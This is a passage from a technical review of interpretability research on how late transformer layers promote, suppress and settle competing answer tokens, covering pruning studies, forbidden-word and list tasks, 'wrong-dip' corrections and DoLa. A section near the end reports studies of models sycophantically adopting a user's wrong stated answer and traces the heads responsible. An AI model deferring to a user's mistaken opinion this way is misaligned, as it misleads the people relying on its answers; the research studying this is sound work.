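Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by the neuron's activation, and so directly affects the logits. A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens and barely changes the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set. Prediction neurons are most common about 85% of the way through the model and become rarer after that. Suppression neurons are most common in the last few layers. In the strongest Phi models, they make up about 25% of the neurons in a layer, compared with about 15% for prediction neurons.

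Suppression neurons are concentrated in the late layers, which fits the idea that these layers suppress tokens that compete with the leading one. But this doesn't show which tokens are suppressed. They could be wrong answer letters, conversational openings, or tokens left over from an earlier stage. The neurons are also labeled from their weights alone, and a neuron's effect reverses when its activation is negative, so a "suppression" neuron in Llama or Qwen can sometimes promote its tokens.

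Suppression doesn't always sharpen the prediction. In some Pythia models, entropy rises again in the final layers. The later conference abstract of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* renames the fourth and last stage "residual calibration", which covers both rising and falling entropy. Lad and colleagues don't list any instruction-tuned models, so this stage could look different after post-training.

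### Losses that formatting can't explain

*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives good reasons to doubt that the removable layers mainly put an existing answer into words. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues removed about a quarter of the layers from four instruction-tuned models and then retrained what remained. They removed either the layers that changed the stream least or layers from the end of the stack. They retrained on either the replies in an existing dataset or replies that the intact model had written to the same prompts.

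The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentages of the intact model's scores. HumanEval+ tests code writing, and XSUM tests summarization of news articles.

| Layers removed | Replies used in retraining | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least change to the stream | Model's own | 98.4 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| From the end | Model's own | 96.3 | 62.8 | 55.6 | 2.9 |
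| Least change to the stream | Dataset's | 94.3 | 46.9 | 44.4 | 6.8 |

MMLU scores again hold up far better than scores on tasks that require writing. But the summary scores are not a reliable measure of lost ability, because with the same selection of layers, the score rose from 6.8% to 75.4% of the original when only the training replies changed. The low score may reflect a writing style the model learned from the dataset, such as replies of the wrong length, although the study doesn't examine this. Multiple-choice scores can also drop sharply. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct kept only about 55% of its MMLU score after losing the layers that changed its residual stream least.

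Lost mathematical ability is harder to restore. Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the remaining weights of three pruned models on solutions to GSM8K's own training problems, which should favour recovery. Llama reached at best 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen reached 65.2%, compared with 89.4%, and Mistral 11.3%, compared with 46.1%.

Small errors could add up to a loss of this kind even if no single step became much harder. If pruning leaves each step of a solution correct 97% of the time, a solution with 20 independent steps comes out right only 54% of the time. The score on an exam with single-letter answers, each treated as one step, would drop by only 3 points, whatever the missing layers had contributed.

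The researchers tested whether individual steps suffer too by asking 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and examining only the first token of the answer. They compared only the ten digits, so a model couldn't fail by opening with "The" or "Sure". Removing single layers near the middle of Llama still lowered both the probability of the correct digit and the share of questions on which it ranked first. When they removed a quarter of the layers, accuracy fell to an average of 29% across three models. Retraining recovered only part of the loss, and Llama ended at 50%, down from 60% before pruning.

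This test measures answer selection almost in isolation, and selection got worse, so at least some of the removed layers must contribute to the calculation itself. The result is stronger evidence about Llama's middle layers than about its last ones. Qwen, however, often made arithmetic mistakes in its written solutions after deeper layers were removed. One pruned model used a suitable format and a sound plan, and correctly worked out that Gary had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, but gave the daily total as 364 instead of 192.

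Both kinds of loss occur in code. Removing layer 23 from Qwen led to many more unmatched brackets, such as a square bracket closed by a round one. Matching brackets requires keeping track of which ones are open, so the error isn't only one of presentation. Removing some layers from Mistral instead produced malformed code fences, which can make a scoring program reject a reply even if the code inside is correct.

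Mistral also provides the clearest example of a model losing only the form of its answers. Without layer 24, it gave valid responses and then kept rambling, but its task scores didn't drop. In Olmo, layer 24 determines which answer letter the model gives, so a layer's depth is a poor guide to what a model will lose without it.

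## Whether late layers settle a competition between candidates

The hypothesis that late layers settle a competition between candidates would explain their many suppression neurons. It has three parts. First, the middle layers raise the logits of several candidates in parallel. Second, late heads or MLPs change the margins between them, either by raising one candidate (promotion) or by lowering the others (suppression). Third, a different candidate would often win without those late components. The third part matters because a layer that only widens an existing lead doesn't settle the competition.

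### How to recognise suppression

A falling probability is not enough to show that a model has suppressed a token. Suppose X and Y are the only tokens and each has a logit of 5, so each has a probability of 50%. If a late layer raises X to 8 and leaves Y alone, the probability of Y falls to 4.7%. It falls to the same value if the layer leaves X alone and lowers Y to 2, or if it raises both logits, X to 10 and Y to 7.

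Adding a third token, Z, with a logit of 3 makes it easier to tell promotion from suppression. The numbers are again invented.

| What the late layer does | Logits of X, Y, Z | Probability of X | Probability of Y | Probability of Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5, 5, 3 | 46.8% | 46.8% | 6.3% |
| Raises X | 8, 5, 3 | 94.7% | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Lowers Y | 5, 2, 3 | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% |
| Raises X and, by less, Y | 10, 7, 3 | 95.2% | 4.7% | 0.1% |

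Promoting X lowers the probability of Z, whereas suppressing Y raises it, because Z gains some of the probability that Y loses. So if a model has suppressed an answer, we should expect other tokens to become more probable, including some that were never serious candidates.

Logits are more informative than probabilities, but only the differences between logits matter. A component therefore suppresses a token if it lowers that token's logit relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Direct attribution can measure this suppression in an ordinary run, but showing that the winning token depended on it requires an intervention.

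### Answers already on the list

When a model writes a list, it has to avoid answers it has already given, even though they are still correct. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) asked two 32-layer models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to name three cities in a country, three songs by an artist, or three films with an actor. For China, Llama answered Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. Yan and Jia used direct attribution to measure how each layer's attention and MLP changed the logits of the first tokens of the subject (here, the country) and all three answers.

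In the middle layers, attention mainly brought the subject to the last position. From there on, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers, including any already given. Starting at layer 28, attention lowered the logits of the answers already given, and the MLPs' contributions to those answers fell too. In the last few layers, both components raised the answers' logits again, especially those of answers not yet given.

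Yan and Jia also calculated separately what attention to each part of the prompt contributes. In the late layers, attention to an earlier answer lowered that answer's logit. Attention from the last position to itself raised the logits of all three answers, most of all the one the model was about to write. Late attention therefore promotes every valid answer while suppressing those already given.

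The MLPs can suppress a used answer only if attention has carried information about that answer to the last position. To test this, the researchers blocked attention from the last position to the earlier answers and compared the MLPs' outputs with and without the block. The late MLPs gave lower logits to used answers and higher logits to new ones when attention was intact than when it was blocked. The MLPs evidently strengthen the suppression that attention begins and also use the earlier answers to recall further ones.

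This is good evidence that the model raises several candidates in parallel and suppresses used ones in the late layers, because it rests on logits and the logits of used and unused answers diverge. It is weaker evidence that the late layers determine which answer the model gives. In another experiment, the researchers added noise to the earlier answers and then restored individual components to their normal state. Restoring attention at the last position had its largest effects in both the middle and the last layers. But noise in the earlier answers can disrupt recall as well as suppression, so the experiment doesn't isolate the late suppression of repeats. It is also unclear how the model chooses between two unused cities. The late layers give the next answer the largest boost, but that answer may already have been ahead.

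The analysis covers only lists in which all three answers were correct, so it excludes more than 85% of the song and film prompts. It is also unclear whether different heads do the promoting and the suppressing. Yan and Jia counted a head as promoting or suppressing a token if its contribution was more than one standard deviation above or below the average for its layer. Heads that often promoted also tended to suppress often, which they take as a sign that the two processes may not be independent. However, heads with larger outputs will cross both thresholds more often, so output size could produce the same correlation.

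### A word the prompt forbids

Forbidding a word creates a more direct conflict, because the prompt rules out the answer the model would otherwise give. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 2,500 prompts that call for a single word, such as "The capital of France is", each with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The published results come from a full rerun, after the first version of the preprint contained several errors, including a logit lens that applied the final normalisation twice at the last layer.

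The model used the banned word in 5% of samples when the word's initial probability was below 20%, and in 44% when it was 80% or more. The table covers only words with an initial probability of 80% or more. A prompt counts as a success if the model's most probable answer under the ban avoided the word. Probabilities are for the word's first token, and contributions are in logits.

| | Successes | Failures |
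|---|---|---|
| Probability without the ban | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Probability with the ban | 0.22 | 0.86 |
| MLP contribution at the last layer, with the ban | +9.7 | +12.4 |
| Attention contribution at the last layer, with the ban | −1.2 | −0.8 |

Part of the gap between 0.22 and 0.86 follows from the definition of a failure, since the word can't appear unless its probability stays fairly high. The 0.22 may also overstate how much of the forbidden word's probability remains in the successes. In these cases, the probability of the whole word fell by 0.90 on average, more than that of its first token, presumably because the same token can begin other words.

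With the logit lens, successes and failures look the same until layer 22 of the model's 28 layers (counting from 0). Over the last six layers, the word's probability under the ban keeps rising in failures, but in successes it peaks around layer 25 and then falls.

In the last layers, attention lowers the forbidden word's logit, while the MLPs raise it in both successes and failures. At the last layer, the two contributions add up to about 8.5 logits in successes and 11.6 in failures. Nearly nine tenths of this difference comes from the MLP, which raises the word's logit less in successes. Even in successes, the last layer as a whole raises the logit, so the word's probability can fall there only if other tokens gain more, or if the layer's output enlarges the residual stream so much that the final normalisation shrinks the word's earlier lead. Rana did not report contributions to rival tokens,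 so "suppression" in this study mostly means a smaller increase in the word's logit, with a modest reduction from attention.

The patching results make a stronger case for the late layers. In 250 prompts, half of them successes, Rana replaced the state at the last position under the ban with the state from the run without it. In successes, doing this after the last layer raised the banned word's probability by 0.38. A patch after the last layer always recovers the full effect, so 0.38 is the ban's average effect in this sample. Replacing the state after layer 25 raised the probability by at most 0.07. The last two layers can therefore produce about four fifths of the ban's effect even when the state they receive contains none of it.

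Only attention can bring the instruction to the last position, so the heads in those two layers must matter more than their small direct contributions suggest. Replacing the attention output of any single layer changed the probability by no more than 0.10, perhaps because the other layer's heads could still retrieve the instruction. This supports the claim that late layers can change which candidate wins, at least when the model obeys the ban.

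Naming a word can also make it more likely. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of failures and 13% of successes. In the patching sample, restoring the state from the run without the ban lowered the word's probability in failures by up to 0.15. That result doesn't describe a typical failure, because the sample gives equal weight to words that were unlikely until the prompt mentioned them. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so attention to the word doesn't explain the failures.

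### Suppressing heads in an older model

An earlier study, *Forbidden Facts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023, a different team from that of *My Answer is C*), measured how much each attention head in the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 suppressed a forbidden word. The prompts asked for a fact, such as the state in which the Golden Gate Bridge stands, and forbade either the correct answer ("California") or an incorrect one ("Florida"). Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds more than a thousandfold on average. The researchers kept only questions with at least a hundredfold reduction, so selection partly explains the size of this effect.

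They measured changes in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between a token's probability and the combined probability of all other tokens. If a component raises only one token's logit, that token's log-odds rise by the same amount. Near 0% or 100%, such a change can be large and barely affect the probability. For example, raising a token's logit by 9.2 takes its probability from 99% to 99.9999%, an increase of less than one percentage point. Log-odds still don't show whether the token's own logit changed or the logits of other tokens did.

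The 7-billion-parameter model's final state at the last position is a sum of 1,057 parts: the original embedding, 1,024 head outputs and 32 MLP outputs. Wang and colleagues took parts from a run in which the correct answer was forbidden and transplanted them into the final sum of a run with a different forbidden word. They held the other parts fixed, so the transplant could not change the outputs of later components. The 35 most important parts (28 heads and 7 MLPs) reproduced the whole suppression of the correct answer. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models needed 36 and 34 parts. These counts are for matching the net effect, since some of the remaining parts counteract the suppression.

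The ten most important heads gave the forbidden word 19.6% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads. Their weights also show that when such a head attends to a word, it tends to lower that word's score relative to other words, which is suppression in the strict sense. This suppression isn't confined to the last layers, since the most important head is in layer 18 (counting from 0), only 59% of the way through the stack.

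The model's replacement answers also suggest suppression. When the ban removed the correct answer, the model usually gave the next-ranked answer that wasn't a variant of the forbidden word. For example, if its ranking without the ban was "Football", "Futbol", "FOOT" and "Tennis", it would answer "Tennis". This can happen if the late components push down the top answer and its close variants and leave the rest of the ranking largely intact.

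The same heads can suppress a correct answer that isn't banned. When the only banned word was the irrelevant "floor", the 7-billion-parameter model answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. After Wang and colleagues described the assistant as "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Replacing the outputs of the three strongest suppressing heads with those from the original run brought "California" back to 59.9%, and also replacing the outputs of the four strongest MLPs raised it to 94.3%.

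In the 13-billion-parameter model, suppressing the answer with the same trick made a conversational opening, "Sure thing!", the most likely reply, so a change aimed at the content also changed the form. The researchers did not find a version that worked on the 70-billion-parameter model, but they had analysed its heads in less detail.

### A known fact against a copied word

Something a model learned in training can also compete with something in the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) gave base models prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with the fact, "Apple", or copy "Google". GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, favoured the copied word in 96% of 10,000 prompts.

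Attention contributed more than the MLPs to the copied word's lead, and only the attention in the last layer favoured the fact. Two heads, one in each of the last two layers, accounted for about 70% of all the head contributions against the copied word. They lowered its logit by 1.13 and 1.05, more than any other head in the network. The fact benefited because these heads suppressed the copied word. They did not promote the fact, and their contribution to its logit was also below the average for their layers.

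An intervention supports this reading. Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the copied word by five, which raised the share of factual answers from 4% to 50%. Removing the heads lowered the share from 4.13% to 0.65%. In Pythia-6.9B, increasing the attention of three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. The copied word nearly always wins in GPT-2, so the two heads don't usually determine the winner, but they can when strengthened.

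Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found a flaw in the original data. The prompts were supposed to cover facts that each model knew, but the fact was GPT-2 small's top prediction in only 5,179 of the 10,000 cases. After they corrected this, the main results held in both models. They also found more evidence that the heads suppress the copied word rather than promote the fact. When they replaced the repeated sentence with a question ("What company developed iPhone?") and strengthened the same two heads, GPT-2 copied the word in only 175 of 4,329 cases. In about 1,400 cases it gave neither the copied word nor the fact. Other tokens became more likely as the copied word became less likely, as in the invented example with Z.

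The mechanism carried over poorly to Llama 3.1 8B, a newer base model. One head in layer 27 clearly promoted the copied word, but support for the fact was spread over many heads. Switching off that head, or strengthening the two heads that most promoted the fact, raised the share of factual answers from 15% to only 22%. Dotsinski and colleagues consider two explanations: the larger model may spread the work more widely, or the logit lens may miss the specialised heads.

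About half of each word's final logit appeared in Llama's last layer. A rise shared by both candidates does little to the margin between them, so this jump is weak evidence of a late decision. The formula given for the lens also omits the final normalisation. If the researchers calculated the logits that way, a last layer that merely enlarged the residual stream would produce the same jump.

The effect also depends heavily on the prompt. Asking GPT-2 a question instead of repeating the sentence raised the share of factual answers to 49.8%, slightly above the 46.2% reached by strengthening the heads with the original wording. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts concern cars or computers, where the product's name often includes the company's, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". In most other subject areas, the copied word still usually won even with the heads strengthened. The study is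 therefore solid evidence that late heads can suppress a candidate, but the two heads in GPT-2 are a poor model of how larger networks settle such conflicts.

### The suppressing MLPs that researchers didn't find

The clearest negative result comes from a task where the model chooses between two words. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) mainly studied how the 36-layer Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 weighs sooner rewards against later ones. In a separate experiment, they asked it whether a goal was short-term or long-term. The next token should be "short" for "cook a warm dinner for the family" and "long" for "become a top chef in the city". They used 160 pairs of goals that the model had classified correctly.

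The researchers copied the state at the last position from one prompt of each pair into the other, one layer at a time. States from layers 0 to 19 had no effect on the margin between the two words. By layer 27, a copied state restored roughly 80% of the margin, and the remaining layers added the rest. The right answer's log-probability had also made 90% of its change by layer 26 or 27. The wrong answer's log-probability didn't reach that point until layer 32 when "long" was wrong, and until layer 35, the last, when "short" was wrong. The model therefore seemed to suppress the wrong answer in a separate, later phase.

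Rios-Sialer and colleagues first looked for the source in attention. The four layers whose attention mattered most (21, 24, 26 and 30) raised the log-probability of the right answer much more than they lowered that of the wrong one, by at least four to one in seven of eight comparisons. They therefore suspected that the MLPs in layers 28 to 35 were suppressing the wrong answer.

When they copied the MLP outputs separately, the data did not support this. The three MLPs that most consistently favoured the right answer, in layers 27, 28 and 31, also did so mostly by promoting it rather than by suppressing the wrong one. The strongest restored only 13% of the margin, compared with 31% for the strongest attention layer. When "long" was the right answer, the MLPs in layers 27 and 28 even made the wrong answer slightly more likely. No single MLP lowered the wrong answer's log-probability by anything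 close to the total drop. The researchers conclude that the late suppression accumulates from many small contributions by both attention and MLPs.

Two late MLPs behaved differently. The one in layer 33 strongly raised the log-probability of "short" when that was the right answer. The one in layer 35 lowered it when "short" was right and raised it when "short" was wrong, so it worked against the correct answer in both cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues can't rule out that these effects come from an interaction with the unembedding or from the final normalisation. They raise this possibility only for these two MLPs, not for the late suppression as a whole.

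There may have been no separate suppression. If "short" and "long" hold nearly all the probability, a steady rise in the right answer's margin looks like promotion followed by suppression. Suppose the right answer starts 6 logits behind. As it draws level, its log-probability rises by 5.3, while the wrong answer's falls by only 0.7. As it then moves 6 logits ahead, its log-probability rises by only 0.7, while the wrong answer's falls by 5.3, because the right answer's log-probability is already close to its maximum of zero. The researchers would therefore have observed the same order even if every layer only raised the right answer's logit.

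The same problem affects the finding that individual components mostly promote the right answer. Each test starts from a run in which the wrong answer leads. If a copied output moves the margin from −6 to −5, the right answer's log-probability rises by 1.0 and the wrong answer's falls by 0.004, whether the output raised the right answer's logit or lowered the wrong answer's. The ratios in the experiment were much less extreme, but the bias is in the same direction. The log-probabilities therefore can't show that attention and MLPs promote the right answer rather than suppress the wrong one. Direct attribution of the two words' logits, measured against the rest of the vocabulary, could distinguish promotion from suppression.

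The result on margins doesn't depend on this distinction. If one late MLP settled the competition, copying its output should restore much of the margin between "short" and "long", whichever logit it changed. No late MLP's output did this, and most of the margin was already in place by layer 27. For this task, the evidence counts against a decisive late component and against the idea that the last eight layers usually determine the winner. The experiment used only one model and one sentence template, and it left out the 40 pairs that the model got wrong.

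Late MLPs may play a larger part in other tasks. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues asked the same model to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, the MLPs in layers 31 and 35 ranked among the four most important components.

The prompts may explain much of the difference between these studies. A used answer, a forbidden word and a copied word all appear in the prompt, where a head can attend to them and lower their logits. The question about goals names both "short-term" and "long-term", so a word's presence in the prompt isn't enough to determine which one to suppress. Multiple-choice questions also list every option letter without marking the wrong ones. Evidence that late heads suppress a repeated or forbidden word is therefore weak evidence that they suppress wrong answer letters.

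## When the last layers correct an answer and when they spoil it

If late layers can change which candidate wins, they can correct a mistake or introduce one. One way to find corrections is to look for questions where the middle layers lean towards the wrong answer but the output is right. In a July 2026 preprint, one researcher called this temporary wrong preference a "wrong-dip" and looked for it in 17 Qwen, Llama and Mistral models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the evidence comes from short, artificial items, so it may not apply to ordinary conversation.

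### A wrong preference halfway through

The main test uses 278 minimal pairs. The two prompts in a pair differ in one detail, such as a negation, that reverses the right answer. Each answer is a single token, so the researcher could follow the margin between the two candidate answers from layer to layer.

The margin on a single prompt would be misleading if the model favoured "yes" whatever the question. The preprint therefore subtracts the margin on one prompt from the margin on another, which gives a difference in differences. In an invented example, one prompt states that a shop is open, the other states that it is not open, and both ask whether customers can go in.

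| Depth | "Yes" minus "no", shop open | "Yes" minus "no", shop not open | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100% | 5.0 | −3.0 | 8.0 |

At 20% of the depth, the model leans towards "yes" equally on both prompts, so the subtraction removes this lean. At 50%, the negation makes "yes" more likely instead of less, so the difference is negative. At the output, the difference is strongly positive. The size of the wrong-dip is how strongly the model prefers the wrong answer between 25% and 90% of the depth.

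The preprint describes the middle layers as committing to the incorrect answer, which is slightly stronger than this measure supports. A negative difference shows that the model responds to the negation in the wrong direction, but the model may still answer one of the two questions correctly. At 50% in the example, the model favours "yes" on both prompts, so it is right about the open shop.

The measure also depends heavily on how the margins are read. The researcher first read them with the logit lens, then checked the readings by transplanting states, as in Patchscopes. For Llama-3-8B, the raw lens gave a dip of 0.72 and the transplant gave 0.023, about thirty times less. Most of Llama's apparent dip probably came from applying the lens to states that the unembedding can't yet decode.

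A transplant could also hide part of a dip, since the layers that decode the state may correct that state. But the transplant still showed a dip of about 0.30 for Qwen2.5-7B, so the lens alone can't explain the effect in that model. The preprint advises against using the raw lens to compare model families.

The dip is larger when the model has to track who did what to whom, a task the preprint calls role binding. On 200 role-binding pairs, the transplanted dip was 0.47 in the 7B Qwen model, compared with 0.16 on negation, and 0.29 in the 8B Llama model, compared with 0.05. So Llama also has a dip when the task requires combining several parts of the prompt.

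### How much of the rescue happens at the end

The 7B model still gets nearly all of its right answers on negation when its last layers contribute less. When the researcher muted the last 15% of layers, accuracy fell only from 98% to 95%. It should have fallen much further if those layers corrected many answers.

This is less surprising given that, according to the preprint, the base models commit to their answer at 52% depth in Qwen2.5-7B and 44% in Llama-3-8B. The dip can lie anywhere between 25% and 90% depth, so a correction just past the middle also counts as a rescue. For negation, "late" mostly seems to mean after the dip, not in the last few layers.

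Role binding gives better evidence that the last layers correct answers. When the same layers were muted, 29.3% of the items with a large dip flipped to the wrong answer, compared with 3.4% of those with a small dip. The last layers therefore matter much more for answers that the middle layers had made less likely.

The researcher also damaged the models with methods that developers use to make them smaller. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation, while block dropping and structured pruning remove whole parts of the network. Items with a large dip were three to seven times as likely to flip under such damage to the late layers, although pruning in general affects much more than late corrections.

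A large dip does not seem to be just a sign of a difficult item with a thin margin at the output. Any damage might flip the answer to such an item, including quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A thin final margin predicted the few failures under quantization moderately well (a correlation of about −0.30 to −0.35), but the dip hardly predicted them (0.06 to 0.12). If the dip were only another sign of a thin margin, it should have predicted these failures too.

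Harder-looking questions do not always have larger dips. The researcher wrote four versions of the role-binding task, a basic one and three that added a distractor, a second relation, or more distance between the relation and the question. After compression of its late layers, the 8B Llama model flipped on 62% of the basic items, 64% of those with a distractor, 90% of those with a second relation, and 14% of those with more distance. The last figure is low because of a design flaw, since those prompts restated the relation close to the question.

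### Training can deepen the dip

The transplanted dip on negation changes in different directions between the base model and the instruction-tuned model:

| Model | Change in the dip after instruction tuning |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 |

These changes would also explain why the preprint gives two values for the same family, about 0.16 and 0.30 for Qwen and 0.05 and 0.02 for Llama. Within Qwen2.5, the increase first appears at 3 billion parameters and is largest at 32 billion. In the newer Qwen3-8B, the dip shrinks instead, though not significantly. So instruction tuning as such doesn't create a late rescue. The developers' training methods differ in many ways, and the comparison can't show which differences matter. It also covers only the margin between two answers, whereas the convergence gap between base and instruction-tuned models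 covers the whole vocabulary.

In a more controlled experiment, the researcher used different methods to fine-tune base models with LoRA on the same small dataset. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning rewarded only the right output. A second method added a penalty whenever the logit lens favored the wrong answer between 30% and 85% of the depth. Because this penalty was based on the logit lens, the table gives the dips measured by transplanting states instead.

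| Model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.129 | 0.360 | 0.043 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.230 | 0.378 | 0.068 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.049 | 0.021 | −0.061 |

Ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled the dip in the smaller Qwen model, but this couldn't be seen from the output alone, because both methods brought the Qwen models to nearly perfect accuracy. A loss on the final token rewards a right answer equally whether the model reaches it early or reverses a wrong preference in the last layers. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always deepen the dip, however, since it made Llama's smaller.

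The two families also differed when the researcher trained them to reverse their answers, though both learned to do so perfectly within 150 steps. Qwen2.5-7B still showed its old preference in the middle layers, with a dip of 1.13, and committed to its answer at 64% of its depth instead of 52%. Llama-3-8B committed slightly earlier than before, at 41% instead of 44%. It seems that Qwen learned to override its old preference in the late layers, while Llama changed the preference itself.

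Removing the dip made the 7B Qwen model more robust to compression of its middle layers. After compression, it scored 94% on new items when trained with the penalty and 87% after ordinary fine-tuning, averaged over three runs. But a model can also be robust without a small dip. In a separate comparison at the same size, training only the last quarter of the layers gave 96% after compression, compared with 93% with the penalty. The researcher treats this as an exception, but it weakens the case for using the dip to predict which models will stay accurate after compression.

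### The right option but the wrong letter

A model can arrive at the right option and still fail to produce its letter. The preprint tests this on short stories that are closer to natural text than the minimal pairs. The 8B Llama model's accuracy was 0.542 when it had to generate an option letter and 0.854 when the researcher instead scored the probability of each whole option phrase. These figures match 52 and 82 right answers out of 96 stories.

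Anyone who recorded only the letter would count the 30 extra right answers as failures of late correction. In most of them, the model apparently favoured the right option but couldn't turn that preference into the label. The preprint treats this conversion as a separate "answer interface", which can fail whether or not an item has a large dip. As damage to the network increases, the interface tends to break down suddenly in Qwen models but weakens gradually in Llama.

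As with the recognition-only answers of pruned models, however, the higher score may overstate how often the model would produce the right answer unprompted.

### Copying false examples

Late layers can also turn a right answer into a wrong one when the prompt contains mistakes to copy. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) showed models up to 40 labelled examples before asking them to classify a new text. In one condition, all the labels were consistently wrong. For example, every positive film review was labelled "negative". The researchers tested eight base models and three instruction-tuned ones on 14 datasets and compared only the valid labels with each other.

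Measured with the logit lens, accuracy in the early layers was similar with true and false examples. It then diverged at what Halawi and colleagues call critical layers. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model from 2021, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After that point, accuracy kept rising with true examples and fell with false ones. The three instruction-tuned models showed the same decline.

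The researchers then switched off different parts of GPT-J after layer 16. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Switched off after layer 16 | False examples | True examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4 | 65.5 |
| Attention | 47.6 | 64.5 |
| MLPs | 38.0 | 65.8 |
| Both | 47.7 | 64.0 |

Removing late attention raised GPT-J's accuracy by 10 points after false examples and lowered it by only 1 point after true ones. Removing the MLPs changed little in either case. The effect was much smaller in GPT-NeoX-20B, where removing all the late layers raised accuracy after false examples from 45.2% to 46.1%, a gain smaller than the standard error of 1.5 points.

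The responsible heads, which Halawi and colleagues call false induction heads, attend to earlier examples from the same class and raise the probability of those examples' labels. They picked the five strongest in GPT-J, about 1% of its heads, using a toy task with labels such as "animal" and "sport". On that task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Switching them off closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between true and false examples across the 14 real datasets, while removing five random heads hardly helped. When only half the labels were false, the five heads accounted for 15% of the gap.

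The late layers may not be making a mistake in this experiment. A user who labels 40 positive reviews "negative" may want the model to continue the pattern. The researchers call the labels false because they conflict with the ordinary meaning of the words. The early layers seem to rely on that meaning, since stopping early no longer gave better than random accuracy when "A" and "B" replaced "positive" and "negative". The heads that copy a false label could also be the ones that let a model learn an unfamiliar labelling scheme from examples, which users often want.

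### Negation, from the other side

Late attention can also spoil an answer when the prompt is accurate. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on questions involving negation, which open models often get wrong. They found components that handled the negation correctly, but late attention modules promoted simple shortcuts that overrode them. Removing those modules greatly improved accuracy.

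This seems to contradict the preprint on wrong-dips, which also uses negation but finds that late layers correct answers. The choice of questions could explain much of the difference. The preprint's 7B model answered 98% of the negation items correctly, so its last layers could have spoiled very few answers. Zhou and colleagues started from a task with many errors, where a harmful late component is much easier to find. A fair estimate of the net effect would count both the answers that late layers correct and those they spoil, on one set of questions with plenty of each.

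A correction can also be in the right direction but too weak to change the output. According to *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), negation makes certain attention heads attend less to the original answer, which reduces its support while the model promotes alternatives. If the original answer starts with a large enough lead, the model still outputs it. The output is then wrong, but no layer has spoiled a correct answer.

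### Errors that only look late

When a user states a wrong opinion, models often adopt it. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added a user opinion naming a wrong option, such as "I believe the right answer is B", to MMLU questions. Seven models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the logit lens showed the wrong option pulling ahead at around layers 16 to 19 of 32.

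The researchers interpret this as later layers overriding knowledge the model has learned. But their curves show that the model never developed a strong preference for the right answer once the user had stated an opinion. Unlike in the experiments with false examples, there was no settled right answer for the late layers to overturn.

They also tried to confirm by patching that the late layers cause the error. Copying the state at layer 32 from the prompt without an opinion lowered agreement with the user by 36%, and the reverse patch made the model more likely to agree. But layer 32 is the last layer of a 32-layer model, so a patch there would have this effect no matter where the opinion had entered, and the result can't show that the late layers caused the error.

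*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) located the cause more precisely in the same model. It used science questions that the model answered correctly until the user named a wrong option. A control prompt gave no opinion but swapped the letters of two options. The model's chosen letter changed here too, but only because the model followed the correct content to its new label.

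For each layer, they copied the last-position state from the ordinary run into the other two runs. In the control, this had almost no effect before layer 17, then suddenly restored the original letter. In the run with the opinion, it began to restore the right answer at around layer 12. The user's opinion had therefore reached the last position, in a form the logit lens can't show, about five layers before the model retrieved an answer.

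Chen and colleagues then looked for the attention heads involved. In Llama, a small group of heads in the early layers carried the opinion, and removing them greatly reduced agreement with the user while barely affecting accuracy on the ordinary questions. Later heads retrieved whichever answer the model would give, right or wrong, so they seem to work as usual but with a misleading cue. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the opinion was spread over more heads.

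If the user asks only "Are you sure?", they give no alternative answer for the model to register early. A different set of attention heads suppresses the model's original correct answer and promotes a new one. This is closer to a revision that spoils an answer, although the model wrote that answer in an earlier turn.

### Trying to amplify the late layers

If late layers reliably added facts, a program could make a model more truthful by amplifying what they add. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a method on this idea, called DoLa (decoding by contrasting layers). Their example is the capital of Washington State. "Seattle" is a plausible answer at every depth, while the probability of the correct answer, "Olympia", rises in the higher layers. DoLa therefore scores each token by its growth:

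- score = ln(probability at the last layer ÷ probability at an earlier layer)

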